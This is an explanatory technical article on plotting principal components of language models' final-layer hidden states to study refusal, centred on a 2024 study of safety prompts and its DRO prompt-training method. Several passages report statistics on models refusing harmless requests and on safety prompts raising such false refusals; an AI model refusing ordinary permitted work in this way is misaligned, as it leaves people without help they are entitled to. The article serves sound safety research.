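# Principal component analysis of final-layer hidden states for inspecting refusal and safety behaviour in language models

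## How a PCA plot of final-layer states is made

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for summarising high-dimensional data in a few dimensions. It takes a set of vectors (lists of numbers of equal length) and finds the directions along which they vary most. Plotting each vector by its position along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture of the data. Researchers who study the safety of language models plot a model's internal vectors this way, often using the vector that the last layer computes at the end of each prompt. They then check whether harmful and harmless requests fall in different parts of the plot, or whether the requests that the model refuses lie apart from those that it answers.

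The plots are easy to make and to over-interpret. How much can be concluded from one depends on where in the model the vectors come from, what its author counted as a refusal, and the fairly simple algebra that determines which differences between prompts appear on the first two axes.

### From a prompt to the first word of the reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are converted into probabilities, which are the model's prediction of the next token. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. Chat assistants work in the same way, because a conversation is still a sequence of tokens to be continued (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). A chat template converts the messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens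 that mark where each message begins and whose it is. Two chat models built on the same Mistral-7B base mark the user's turn with different tokens, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

The end of the template matters most here. Many templates put a few fixed tokens after the user's text (the post-instruction tokens), and the software can add a "generation prompt", a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Some models have no such marker, so the option has no effect on them. The "last token" in a study is therefore often part of the template rather than the last word of the request. This is useful because the token is the same for every prompt, so any difference between two prompts' vectors at that position must come from the text before it. But a researcher who leaves out the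 generation prompt measures at a different token from one who includes it, and their plots may differ for that reason alone.

Every token starts as a vector of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, or transformer blocks. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Each block adds two updates to it. An attention module first adds information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds an update computed from each token's state separately. Because the updates are added together, a researcher can measure what each one contributes. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) does this with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a label (here harmful or harmless) from hidden states. One probe uses the states before a module's update, and another uses the states after it. The second probe's gain in performance over the first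 measures how much further apart the update has moved the harmful and harmless prompts.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives the dimensions for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. It has 28 blocks, hidden states of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. One pass over a prompt, before the model has generated anything, gives 29 vectors at the last position: the starting vector and one per block. The model normalises the last of them and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which has one row of 2,048 numbers per vocabulary token. The score of token *t* is

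score(*t*) = *u*ₜ · norm(*h*),

where *h* is the final-layer hidden state at the last token, *u*ₜ is the row for *t*, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Nothing else enters the calculation. Whatever the model has computed about the request can affect the first token of the reply only through this one vector, which is the main attraction of plotting it.

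"Final layer" can mean the hidden state before or after normalisation. Kazei stores the layer-28 state after normalisation, but his experiments that alter the hidden state change it before normalisation. Normalisation rescales the numbers, so the two versions may give different plots.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to help with the user's request. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals tend to open with stock phrases. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply across a set of harmful requests, as in "I cannot assist with that request". For harmless requests, the most probable first token was "Here", at only 0.26. The first token is therefore an easily measured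 proxy for refusal in this model, but a plot of the final-layer state could separate the two groups simply because their replies begin with different words.

A reply can begin like a refusal without being one. Kazei altered the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B so that every reply began like a refusal, but only about a third of the replies were actually refusals. Most studies therefore score the whole reply, either by searching it for refusal phrases or by having a second model judge it.

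In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) identified refusals of harmless requests by searching the replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I am not able". They found phrase matching unreliable for harmful requests, because models refuse in more forms than a list can cover and may open with a refusal phrase but then comply. They therefore gave those replies to LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, and counted every safe reply as a refusal. That is reasonable for requests known to be harmful, although a reply that misunderstands the question and answers something innocuous would presumably count as a refusal too. They also sampled 20 replies to each request so that they could estimate a probability of refusal for each prompt instead of recording a single yes or no.

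Kazei rejected phrase matching as brittle and had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own answers as correct, wrong or refused. These refusals are of a different kind, because the questions are factual and harmless, and the model declines only some of those about events after its training data ended. Kazei attributes the refusals to the cue that a question is about later events, and not to uncertainty as such, because the model failed about two thirds of the time on obscure older facts and never refused. A second grader with web search relabelled all 784 answers and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.78 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That agreement is good, but some of the points in any plot that relies on such labels will still have the wrong colour.

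### From stored vectors to a picture

The researcher first chooses the prompts. Zheng and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all of the form "How to …", and ran each in four conditions: alone, and with each of three safety prompts, which are system instructions to avoid harmful content. This makes eight groups and 800 inputs. The researcher formats each input with the chat template, runs the model over it once and stores the final-layer hidden state at the last token. Replies are needed only for the refusal labels, so the model does not have to generate any at this stage. The result is a table with one row per input and one column per dimension of the hidden state.

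The rest is linear algebra. With *n* stored vectors *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the researcher first computes their mean *a* and subtracts it from each, so that the cloud of points has its centre at zero. The next step is the covariance matrix,

*C* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *a*)(*x*ᵢ − *a*)ᵀ,

a square table that records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. For any direction *v* of length 1, the variance of the data along *v* is *v*ᵀ*Cv*. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction that makes this quantity as large as possible, and the second (PC2) is the direction that makes it as large as possible among those at right angles to the first. Both are eigenvectors of *C*, which means that they satisfy *Cv* = λ*v* for some number λ, the eigenvalue, and λ equals the variance along *v*. Software computes the eigenvectors directly and sorts them by eigenvalue.

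Putting the first two eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix *V* gives the projection, which Zheng and colleagues write as

*g*(*x*) = *V*ᵀ(*x* − *a*).

Projecting onto the first two principal components turns each hidden state into two numbers, the coordinates of its dot on the plot. If *v* is an eigenvector, −*v* is too, so a difference between plots in whether harmful prompts are on the left or the right has no meaning.

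The researcher colours the dots by label only after the projection is made. PCA computes the mean, covariance matrix and eigenvectors without the labels, so shuffling the labels would not change the axes. A visible separation is therefore stronger evidence than one from a method that uses the labels to choose its axes, because such a method can separate almost any two small groups when each vector has thousands of coordinates. Kazei used the labels to draw a projection of layer 18 and added a plain PCA of the same states as a control. A classifier given only the two PCA coordinates told refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, against 73.2% for always guessing the larger class. In his unsupervised plots, the classes mix heavily at layer 14, and the refusals form a separate cluster by layer 28.

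The choice of colours is separate from the choice of axes, and the same dots can be coloured by different labels. Zheng and colleagues coloured theirs once by harmfulness and once by the measured probability of refusal. They also used logistic regression, a simple classifier, to draw boundary lines, which depend on the labels even though the positions of the dots do not. When two labels go together, a reader cannot tell from the plot which one is responsible for a cluster. For example, all 147 refusals in Kazei's data were answers to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year, so a cluster of refusals is also a cluster of questions with recent dates. Kazei addressed this outside the plot by training another probe to distinguish refusals from wrong answers within the recent questions alone.

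Studies often report the explained variance of each plotted component, which is the share of the total variance that lies along it. This is the component's eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, λⱼ / Σλ. The shares vary considerably between models, even for the same prompts. For llama-2-chat, Zheng and colleagues report 36.6% for PC1 and 18.2% for PC2, so their plot displays a little over half of the variance. For codellama-instruct, the figures are 19.9% and 3.4%, so the plot displays less than a quarter. That model's third component explains 3.2%, nearly as much as the second, so a slightly different set of prompts might well have produced a different vertical axis.

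Explained variance is the share of the hidden states' total spread that a plot displays, and it is calculated without the prompts' labels. A plot may therefore display 90% of the variance and omit the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, or display 20% and include nearly all of that difference.

### When a group difference reaches the first axis

How much of the variance comes from the difference between two groups is something one can work out exactly. Suppose that a share *p* of the prompts is harmful and the remaining 1 − *p* harmless, that the hidden states scatter around their own group's mean with the same covariance matrix *W* in both groups, and that δ is the mean of the harmful group minus the mean of the harmless one. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, nearer to the larger group. Measured from there, the harmful mean sits at (1 − *p*)δ and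 the harmless mean at −*p*δ. Weighting each group by its share, the spread of the two means contributes

*p*(1 − *p*)²δδᵀ + (1 − *p*)*p*²δδᵀ = *p*(1 − *p*)δδᵀ,

and the total covariance is this plus the scatter within the groups:

*C* = *W* + *p*(1 − *p*)δδᵀ.

*Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives a slightly more general form of the formula, in which each group has its own within-group covariance and *W* is the weighted average of these covariances.

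The second term adds variance along δ and none at right angles to it. If δ lines up with an eigenvector of *W* that has within-group variance *w*, the total variance in that direction is *w* + *p*(1 − *p*)|δ|², where |δ| is the distance between the group means. That direction is PC1 if its total variance is larger than the variance in every other direction. Otherwise, PC1 reflects some unrelated property of the prompts, such as their length or topic. If δ does not line up with an eigenvector of *W*, PC1 is generally a mix of the group difference and other sources of variation.

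In a simple example, the hidden states vary along just two directions. Along the first, the refusal axis, the within-group variance is 1 and the group means are 4 apart. Along the second, which is unrelated to refusal, the variance is 4 and the means are equal. With equal groups, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so the total variance along the refusal axis is 1 + 0.25 × 4² = 5. This is larger than the variance of 4 along the second direction, so the refusal axis is PC1. (This matches a formula in *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (2025), in which the largest eigenvalue for two equal groups with within-group variance 1 and means |δ| apart is 1 + ¼|δ|².) If only 10% of the prompts are harmful, *p*(1 − *p*) falls to 0.09 and the variance along the refusal axis falls to 1 + 0.09 × 4² = 2.44, which makes it PC2.

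| Share of harmful prompts | Variance on refusal axis | Variance on unrelated axis | PC1 | Explained variance of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 4.00 | refusal axis | 56% |
| 30% | 4.36 | 4.00 | refusal axis | 52% |
| 25% | 4.00 | 4.00 | undetermined | 50% |
| 10% | 2.44 | 4.00 | unrelated axis | 62% |

Only the mix of prompts changes between rows. The model is the same, and the group means are always 4 apart. If the scatter is bell-shaped, a threshold halfway between the means always puts about 2% of each group on the wrong side. PC1 explains more variance in the last row than in the first, although it no longer carries any information about refusal. A two-dimensional plot of the last row would still show the two groups, one above the other. But hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and a second unrelated direction with a variance of, say, 3 would push the refusal axis to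 PC3, which the plot doesn't show.

Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*, explain intuitively why unequal groups do this. The covariance matrix can be written as half the average of (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs of points. When both points belong to the same group, the group mean cancels out of the difference, so the pair gives no information about how far apart the groups are. With equal groups, half of all pairs have one point from each group. That share falls to 18% when 10% of the prompts are harmful, and to about 2% when 1% are. Dong and colleagues propose keeping only the pairs that lie far apart. A researcher who knows the prompts' labels can more simply use groups of equal size.

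PC1 can still separate groups of unequal size if they are far enough apart. Yata and Aoshima (2015), in *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data*, prove that for any fixed group shares, PC1 approaches the direction of the mean difference as the largest variance within the groups becomes negligible relative to the squared distance between them. In the example, the ratio is 4 to 16, which is not negligible, so the direction of PC1 depends on the group shares. Refusals made up 18.8% of the answers in Kazei's data, so *p*(1 − *p*) was about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for equal groups, but they still formed a visible cluster at layer 28.

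A PCA plot can also fail to show a clean separation between groups. Chang (1983) proved in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture* that, for two normally distributed groups, the components with the largest eigenvalues are not always the ones that best separate them. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008) gives the standard illustration of two parallel pancakes, which are wide, flat clouds stacked with a thin gap between them. A flat surface through the gap separates the clouds perfectly, but nearly all the variance lies across their width, so PCA picks out those directions and the clouds overlap in the plot. Overlap in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that a model does not distinguish two kinds of prompt.

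A milder form of this occurs in real hidden states. When Kazei plotted the refused and the wrongly answered questions at layer 28, the line between the two group means lay almost entirely within the plane of the first two components. The direction a probe had learned for telling individual refusals from wrong answers did not, and was at 63° to the line between the means. The wrong answers were also widely scattered in roughly the same direction as that line. In such a case, the plot shows fairly well where the groups are on average but understates how well one could separate them prompt by prompt.

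With more than two groups, the same algebra applies to every pair. In Yata and Aoshima's general version, the total covariance is the average within-group scatter plus one term for each pair of groups, weighted by the product of their shares. The means of *k* groups can differ in up to *k* − 1 independent directions. The eight groups in the study by Zheng and colleagues may therefore need seven directions, but a flat plot shows only two. The two it shows depend on which differences are largest, including those due to harmfulness and those due to adding a safety prompt.

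### What a study has to state

A reader needs certain facts to judge such a plot, starting with which prompts were used and how many were in each group. The group sizes determine *p*(1 − *p*), and the prompts determine what else varies besides harmfulness. If the harmful prompts are commands and the harmless ones are questions, δ also includes the difference between commands and questions.

The next step is to choose the token whose hidden state will be plotted. *HARC* (2026) follows earlier work in reading harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the post-instruction tokens, so a description of the plot needs to include the token position. It also needs to include the layer. *Safety in Batches?* (2026), for instance, takes its PCA plots of Llama-3.1-8B from layer 17, and comparing these with final-layer plots would mix differences between layers with other differences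 between the studies.

Before fitting PCA, some researchers only subtract the mean, while others also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which changes the variances PCA uses to choose its components. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes its scaling and most of the other steps explicitly. The study takes 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and records the final-layer state before the model starts to reason and again before it starts to answer. It then applies standard scaling and fits two components jointly on all four groups of states.

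A joint fit of this kind puts every group on the same axes, so the distances between groups can be compared. Separate fits give each group or condition its own axes, with their own order and arbitrary signs, so a cluster may seem to move from one panel to the next when it hasn't. The drawback of a joint fit is that the difference between the two moments also contributes to the covariance matrix, and may determine the first axis in place of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. A third option is to compute the axes from one set of prompts, the anchor data, and then project other prompts onto them. *Safety in Batches?* does this, using the prompts of Zheng and colleagues as anchors. The axes then have a known source, but they capture only differences that already existed among the anchors. If the new prompts differ from the anchors only in directions perpendicular to both axes,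 the projection removes that difference and the new dots land among the old ones.

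## Safety prompts in eight chat models

Developers often put a safety prompt in front of a conversation because it needs no retraining and makes models refuse harmful requests more often. Zheng and colleagues investigated why this works in a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Later papers cite the study for its method of plotting final-layer hidden states. The eight chat models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters each, so the results are now dated. The study is still an unusually complete example because the researchers also built a training method based on their interpretation of the plots.

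The researchers considered two explanations of how safety prompts work. Under the recognition hypothesis, a model has trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the safety prompt helps it to do so. Under the refusal hypothesis, the model can already tell them apart but often fails to refuse, and the safety prompt makes refusal more likely. If the prompt improves recognition, adding it should move the harmful and harmless requests further apart in the plot. If it only encourages refusal, the two classes should already be separate without it, and adding it should move them both towards the refused requests.

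### Matched questions and three prompts

The researchers wanted any separation to come from harmfulness, not format or length. They had gpt-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's commercial model, write pairs of "How to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, using the same verb. One pair asks how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They dropped pairs whose harmless question gpt-3.5-turbo refused and checked the rest by hand. One of the rejected "harmless" questions was about smuggling important documents past a security checkpoint. Finally, they sampled pairs of similar length, so the 100 harmful questions average 14.0 tokens and the 100 harmless ones 13.8.

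This matching is careful, but it doesn't control the object of the verb. The harmful questions mention crimes, victims and evidence, while the harmless ones mention bridges, cameras and recycling, so the two classes also differ in topic. The filtering also removed borderline cases, and the authors acknowledge that their questions are all clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

They used three safety prompts. The "default" prompt, which Meta published with Llama 2, lists the kinds of content to avoid. The "mistral" prompt is a slightly modified version of one from the company Mistral. The "short" prompt is the first two sentences of the default one, and only the last three of its 17 words ("while being safe") concern safety.

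Zheng and colleagues used the top-layer hidden state of the last input token for two reasons. They expected it to combine the model's understanding of the question with information about how it will respond. They also expected this information to be arranged along straight directions, as PCA assumes, because the model computes its next-token scores from this state by a linear map. The second reason supports looking for a refusal direction in this state, but it doesn't imply that the direction will be among the two components with the most variance.

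### Separate classes, with or without a prompt

The authors fitted one PCA per model jointly to the eight groups of hidden states. The mix of groups favours two particular differences. Suppose that harmfulness shifts the average hidden state by δ, that each safety prompt shifts it by the same σ, and that neither shift depends on the other. Half of the inputs are harmful and three quarters have a safety prompt, so the covariance matrix is

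*C* = *W* + ¼δδᵀ + (3/16)σσᵀ,

where *W* is the scatter within the groups. If both shifts are large compared with that scatter, the first two components span the plane that contains δ and σ. The authors intended this. They chose the groups so that the leading components would reflect harmfulness and the effect of the safety prompts.

In the plots, a straight line largely separates the harmful questions from the harmless ones even without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt does not noticeably widen the gap. All three prompts move the points in similar directions. In the plots coloured by refusal probability, the points usually move partly at right angles to the boundary line, toward higher refusal probability, most clearly for the harmful questions. The researchers rejected the recognition hypothesis and accepted the refusal hypothesis.

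The models behaved very differently from one another. The table gives the variance explained by the plotted plane, along with statistics on the models' replies.

| Model | PC1 + PC2 | Harmful questions with a compliant reply: no prompt → default | Compliant replies to harmful questions, no prompt | Harmless questions with a refusal: no prompt → default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-chat | 54.8% | 0% → 0% | 0% | 4% → 21% |
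| codellama-instruct | 23.3% | 4% → 1% | 0.4% | 6% → 20% |
| vicuna-v1.5 | 54.1% | 21% → 5% | 3.0% | 1% → 8% |
| orca-2 | 37.1% | 54% → 2% | 16.5% | 0% → 4% |
| mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 25.9% | 65% → 20% | 52.4% | 0% → 5% |
| mistral-instruct-v0.2 | 29.1% | 27% → 0% | 10.4% | 0% → 2% |
| openchat-3.5 | 35.3% | 67% → 12% | 48.0% | 0% → 2% |
| openchat-3.5-1210 | 31.2% | 58% → 3% | 19.0% | 0% → 1% |

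The percentages of questions are worst-case figures, which appear to count a harmful question if any of its 20 replies complied and a harmless question if any of its replies was a refusal. Orca-2, for instance, complied at least once with 54 of the 100 harmful questions but in only 330 of 2,000 replies, an average of about six of the 20 replies to each of those 54 questions. False refusals also look less frequent when counted by reply. With the default prompt, llama-2-chat refused at least once on 21% of the harmless questions but in only 5.6% of the replies. Without a prompt, it refused in 2.7% of the replies.

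The planes leave out between 45% and 77% of the variance, so the paper also plots the third to sixth components. Harmful and harmless questions overlap in these components, and the safety prompts don't separate them. This check was sensible because the planes could miss a real separation. If safety prompts separated the classes along a new direction, at right angles to both δ and σ and with the extra gap equal to η, this would add a variance of only (3/16)|η|² along it, which could easily be smaller than the second component's variance. It could also be smaller than the sixth's, so these plots could miss the separation too. All six components together cover about 72% of the variance for vicuna-v1.5 but only 34% for codellama-instruct.

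The evidence that the classes separate without a safety prompt is stronger than the evidence that safety prompts add nothing. The authors judged the second point from the plots and report no measure of separation with and without a prompt. There is also a ceiling effect, because the model already sorts these questions almost perfectly and the filtering had removed the doubtful ones, where a prompt could have improved recognition more noticeably. A better test of the recognition hypothesis would train one probe on the full hidden states without a safety prompt and another on those with one, then compare their accuracy on new, ambiguous questions.

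### Refused or merely harmful

Across the four conditions, llama-2-chat refused the harmful questions in all 8,000 replies and the harmless ones in 338 of 8,000. Colouring the points by refusal therefore gives almost the same plot as colouring them by harmfulness, and a shift towards refusal is also a shift towards the harmful questions. The safety prompt may have made the model more ready to refuse, or it may have made every question register as more harmful. Either would produce the extra false refusals. This makes the llama-2-chat plot one of the least useful for deciding between the hypotheses, although it displays more of the variance than any other.

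Openchat-3.5 is more informative because, without a safety prompt, it complied in nearly half of its replies to harmful questions, yet its hidden states for these questions were still separate from those for harmless ones. The separation in this model therefore reflects more than the difference between refusing and answering. This fits the refusal hypothesis, under which a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but answers them anyway, although a difference in topic could produce the same two clusters. The last token may also be a poor place to look for harmfulness, since Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), found it represented at an earlier token.

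The refusal direction was fitted to the points from all four conditions, which creates a problem that is easiest to see in openchat-3.5. Across these conditions, harmfulness and refusal disagree in 1,105 of 16,000 replies, and 959 of those are compliant replies to harmful questions asked without a safety prompt. To fit these labels, the logistic regression has to separate harmful questions without a safety prompt from harmful questions with one. It will therefore tilt the refusal direction towards whatever change the safety prompt makes to the hidden state, even if part of that change has nothing to do with refusal. Movement along the refusal direction is then to be expected when a safety prompt is added.

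One could avoid this circularity by fitting the direction only to questions asked without a safety prompt. Those questions provide enough variation, since openchat-3.5 always refused 33 of the 100 harmful ones and complied at least once with the other 67. If adding a safety prompt then moved the questions along that direction, the case would be considerably stronger. The paper shows these movements as arrows but doesn't report their lengths or angles. Those measurements would also help, because almost any arrow in a plane has some component along a given direction.

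### The missing neutral prompt

None of the four conditions uses a system prompt of similar length without safety content. The movement in the plots therefore combines the effects of at least three changes: adding a system message, lengthening the input, and asking for safe answers. All three safety prompts share the first two changes, which might partly explain why they move the points in similar directions.

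The short prompt is almost a control, because its first 14 words only describe a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and ask for helpful answers, and only the last three concern safety. It still cut openchat-3.5's compliant replies to harmful questions from 959 to 69 out of 2,000, and mistral-instruct-v0.1's from 1,047 to 456. Either the three words about safety have a very large effect, or the general description of a well-behaved assistant causes much of the drop. Running the prompt without those three words would have helped to separate these explanations and shown how much of the movement in the plot remains.

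Later work on replies suggests that the concern is real. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which runs classic psychology experiments on language models, reports that giving a model either of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. The experiment did not separate the effect of the personas' traits from the effect of having any assigned identity, and the paper suggests a bare name as the missing control. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models refuse questions outside their assigned task as paragraphs are added to the system prompt. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 18% of off-topic questions with the first paragraph, 75% with six and 71% with all eight. Each paragraph added content as well as length, so the test does not isolate the effect of length, but it shows that refusal can vary greatly with the amount of text in a system prompt.

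Nobody seems to have published the PCA plots with a neutral prompt of matched length. The nearest later test looks only at replies. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts from eight families. One family stresses refusing, and another stresses answering directly and is perhaps the closest thing to a neutral prompt in the study. They analysed the refusals with signal detection theory, which treats the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. With *H* and *F* as the rates of hits and false alarms, and *z* as the function that converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, the two measures are

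*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means that the model's refusals distinguish better between unsafe and safe requests. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is safe. The two hypotheses differ in a similar way, but they concern the model's representations rather than its behaviour.

The choice of prompt mainly changed *c*, which averaged 0.553 under the answering prompts and 0.302 under the refusing ones, and was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, this difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. Making the prompts more explicit also lowered *c*, from 0.506 to 0.363, while *d*′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Prompt family also affected *d*′, but the effect was smaller and varied between models.

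The models include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the pattern is not limited to the small models of 2023. But these three answered only 28 to 30 requests each, and most of the evidence comes from ten open-weight models that received 850. The statistical tests compare system prompts with one another and leave out the condition with no system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that *d*′ measures how well refusals sort the requests, and that a model might recognise harm that its refusals do not reflect.

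In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) report that a one-sentence safety instruction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 13.8% in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model from 2025. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.6% to 19.6%. By the same two formulas, *d*′ rises from about 1.82 to 1.95 and *c* falls from 0.28 to −0.12, so here too the instruction mainly made the model more likely to refuse requests of either kind. Safety prompts may not always increase refusals of harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) added a safety-oriented system prompt to three models. All three gave safer replies, but the prompt's effect on sensitive yet benign requests varied.

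### Training a prompt to move the hidden states

If the refusal hypothesis is right, a better safety prompt would move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Zheng and colleagues built a method to do this, called Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). DRO converts the tokens of a written safety prompt into their starting vectors, then adjusts those vectors by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. The model can process the resulting continuous prompt, which no longer has to correspond to any sequence of words.

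The method first fixes the axes. It fits PCA to the same eight groups and keeps four components, so that *g*(*x*) = *V*ᵀ(*x* − *a*) now turns each hidden state into four numbers. Logistic regression on the measured refusal probabilities then gives a refusal score,

*f*ᵣ(*x*) = *w*ᵣᵀ*g*(*x*) + *b*ᵣ,

where *w*ᵣ is the estimated refusal direction and *b*ᵣ a constant. The fitted *w*ᵣ usually had values close to zero for the third and fourth components, so the authors saw no reason to add more.

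Training compares two hidden states for the same question: *x*₀, with the original written prompt, and *x*′, with the adjusted one. The change in refusal score is

Δᵣ = *f*ᵣ(*x*′) − *f*ᵣ(*x*₀) = *w*ᵣᵀ(*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*₀)),

in which the constant cancels. With *l* = 1 for a harmful question and *l* = 0 for a harmless one, the refusal loss is

*L*ᵣ = −*l* log σ(Δᵣ) − (1 − *l*) log(1 − σ(Δᵣ)),

where σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) (σ here is the logistic function and no longer the shift from above). At the start, Δᵣ is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. For a harmful question, it falls to 0.13 if the score rises by 2, and grows to 2.13 if the score falls by 2. For a harmless question, the signs are reversed. A second loss, *L*ₕ, has the same form but uses a direction fitted to harmfulness instead of refusal, and is meant to preserve the model's ability to tell the classes apart.

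These two losses act on only four dimensions of the hidden state, and training could scramble all the others. DRO therefore adds a penalty. Let *U* be a matrix whose columns are directions at right angles to the four components and to each other, and which together with them span the whole space. Rotating the axes does not change a vector's length, so the total change in the hidden state splits exactly into two parts:

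|*x*′ − *x*₀|² = |*V*ᵀ(*x*′ − *x*₀)|² + |*U*ᵀ(*x*′ − *x*₀)|².

The first part is the movement that training is meant to produce. The penalty is the second part divided by the number of dimensions *d*, *L*ᵤ = |*U*ᵀ(*x*′ − *x*₀)|²/*d*. The full objective is

*L* = *L*ᵣ + *L*ₕ + β*L*ᵤ, with β = 0.001.

The authors trained each prompt for 160 steps on the 200 "How to" questions. They then tested on other kinds of requests: the 100 questions of MaliciousInstruct, which cover ten types of harmful intent, and the first 100 entries of AdvBench, which are commands rather than questions. For comparison, they also trained continuous prompts in the conventional way, on the models' own good and bad replies to the same 200 questions. The table shows compliance with harmful requests when training started from the default prompt.

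| Condition | MaliciousInstruct, eight-model average | AdvBench, eight-model average | AdvBench, mistral-instruct-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 46.9% | 49.4% | 86% |
| Default prompt | 9.8% | 10.3% | 62% |
| Conventional prompt tuning | 5.0% | 6.8% | 26% |
| DRO | 1.6% | 1.4% | 6% |
| DRO without *L*ᵣ | 7.8% | 10.0% | 63% |
| DRO without *L*ₕ | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1% |
| DRO without *L*ᵤ | 1.5% | 1.0% | 5% |

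DRO also reduced refusals on 100 new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. About 70% of that improvement came from llama-2-chat and codellama-instruct, which had been the most prone to false refusals. DRO did not reduce general performance on AlpacaEval, where a model judges replies to ordinary instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. The average win rate was 62.5% before DRO and 63.5% after it, but it dropped to 52.6% without the penalty *L*ᵤ, which protects the other dimensions. On AdvBench requests with an automatically generated adversarial ending, compliance fell from 13.3% with the default prompt to 3.1% with DRO.

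The harmfulness loss contributed little when training started from the default prompt. It mattered more with the short prompt, where removing it raised compliance on AdvBench from 2.5% to 6.1%.

### How far DRO supports the reading of the plot

DRO tests the interpretation in a way that a plot alone cannot. A prompt trained to move hidden states along the refusal direction changed the replies to commands and questions from other sources, as intended for both classes. This should not have happened if the direction had been an accident of the 200 questions.

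The most telling result comes from training without the refusal loss *L*ᵣ, which pushed harmful and harmless questions further apart along the harmfulness direction but did not target refusal. Average compliance on AdvBench barely moved, from 10.3% to 10.0%. If the models had complied because they could not tell the two classes apart well enough, this training should have reduced compliance. In mistral-instruct-v0.1 it did not help at all, whereas adding *L*ᵣ helped a great deal. The evidence is weaker for models like llama-2-chat, where the fitted harmfulness and refusal directions should nearly coincide and there was almost no compliance left to remove. There are also exceptions, such as orca-2, where training without *L*ᵣ still reduced compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 22% to 7%.

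DRO's success does not establish that the refusal direction represents refusal itself. If the direction partly encodes the presence of a safety prompt, DRO would strengthen the prompt's influence on harmful questions and weaken it on harmless ones. This would be just as useful in practice and would produce the same results. Training along another direction in the same four dimensions, unrelated to refusal or harmfulness, would have helped test whether the results are specific to the refusal direction.

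DRO changes the plotted hidden state indirectly, by changing the prompt, which affects every layer and every token of the reply. The final-layer state at the last token determines only the first token of the reply, so moving it could not by itself explain why the rest of the reply is a refusal. Prompts trained with DRO to move this state along the fitted direction also produce more refusals, but the state may well be an indicator of changes that happen earlier in the network. The trained prompts do not help identify those changes. Matching each trained vector to the nearest word in the vocabulary recovered the original text for 18 of the 24 prompts and slightly different text for the other six.

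A further experiment shows that good results are weak evidence of the quality of the axes, since a contaminated direction can evidently still produce an effective safety prompt. The authors replaced the harmful "How to" questions with commands from AdvBench, so the two classes differed in format as well as harmfulness, and used this mismatched set both to fit the axes and to train the safety prompts. Average compliance on MaliciousInstruct was 1.6%, the same as with the matched questions. Only the AlpacaEval win rate fell, from 63.5% to 59.0%, which the authors attribute to the spurious difference in format. The choice of safety prompts used to fit the axes affected compliance somewhat more. When the authors fitted the axes with the default prompt alone and then trained the short one, compliance was 4.1%, compared with 2.3% when they fitted the axes with all three.

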